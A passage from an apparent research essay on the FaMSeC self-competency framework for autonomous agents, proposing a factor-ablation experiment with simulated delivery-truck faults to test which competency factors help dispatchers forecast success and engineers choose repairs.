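FaMSeC is mainly test-based, but it also learns a surrogate for the trusted solver and relies on experts to choose standards. A truck could score any of the five factors with a test, a learned model or a set of facts, so the survey's classes aren't an alternative to the factors.

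Some methods in the survey's classes also fill FaMSeC's gaps. Aguado and colleagues built a knowledge-based system that lets an underwater vehicle diagnose its own faults and reconfigure itself. Israelsen and colleagues object that such systems need a lot of specialised knowledge and don't scale well to very uncertain tasks. They also say that some other measures, including those of physical signals, don't relate directly to the quality of decisions. But a hot processor or a worn motor matters as much as a shallow search to whether the truck will arrive.

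### How an experiment could decide

Removing one factor at a time in an experiment could test the list better than further argument. The subset tests by Cao and colleagues come closest, but they removed groups of checkers rather than FaMSeC factors and measured only forecasts. The Boulder delivery study varied the ratings shown to participants, who could only send the truck or cancel the run, so it couldn't show whether solver quality helps people choose the right repair.

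A fuller experiment could work as follows:

1. Engineers create simulated deliveries with known faults, such as a misread command, a gang that is faster than the model assumes, a planner that looks too few moves ahead, or a faulty position sensor. They also include deliveries without faults.
2. They produce a report with all five factors for each delivery, and other versions with one factor missing.
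3. They measure how accurately each version predicts success, how many points dispatchers earn with it, and how often engineers use it to choose the right repair.

If removing a factor made none of these results worse, it could be dropped from the list. Removing solver quality should leave the forecasts unchanged but make it harder to choose a repair, which would be a reason to keep it. The experiment could also reveal a missing factor, for example if a sensor fault and a wrong transition probability produced the same five scores but needed different repairs.

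Removing only one factor at a time could be misleading because some of them overlap. Model validity and past performance can use the same logs, so removing either one might do little harm even if removing both would do a lot. Testing every combination of the five factors would take 32 versions of the report. With 50 participants per version, measuring human decisions would take 1,600 people, about six times as many as the Boulder study had.

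Interpretation, model validity and past performance don't have formulas yet, so they would also need stand-ins. Engineers could use the agreement between the user's and the agent's rankings of trips for interpretation, the surprise index for model validity, and a weighted success rate for past performance. A poor result might reflect the stand-in rather than the factor. The forecasting part needs only simulated deliveries, so researchers could run it first and try several stand-ins before they recruit participants.
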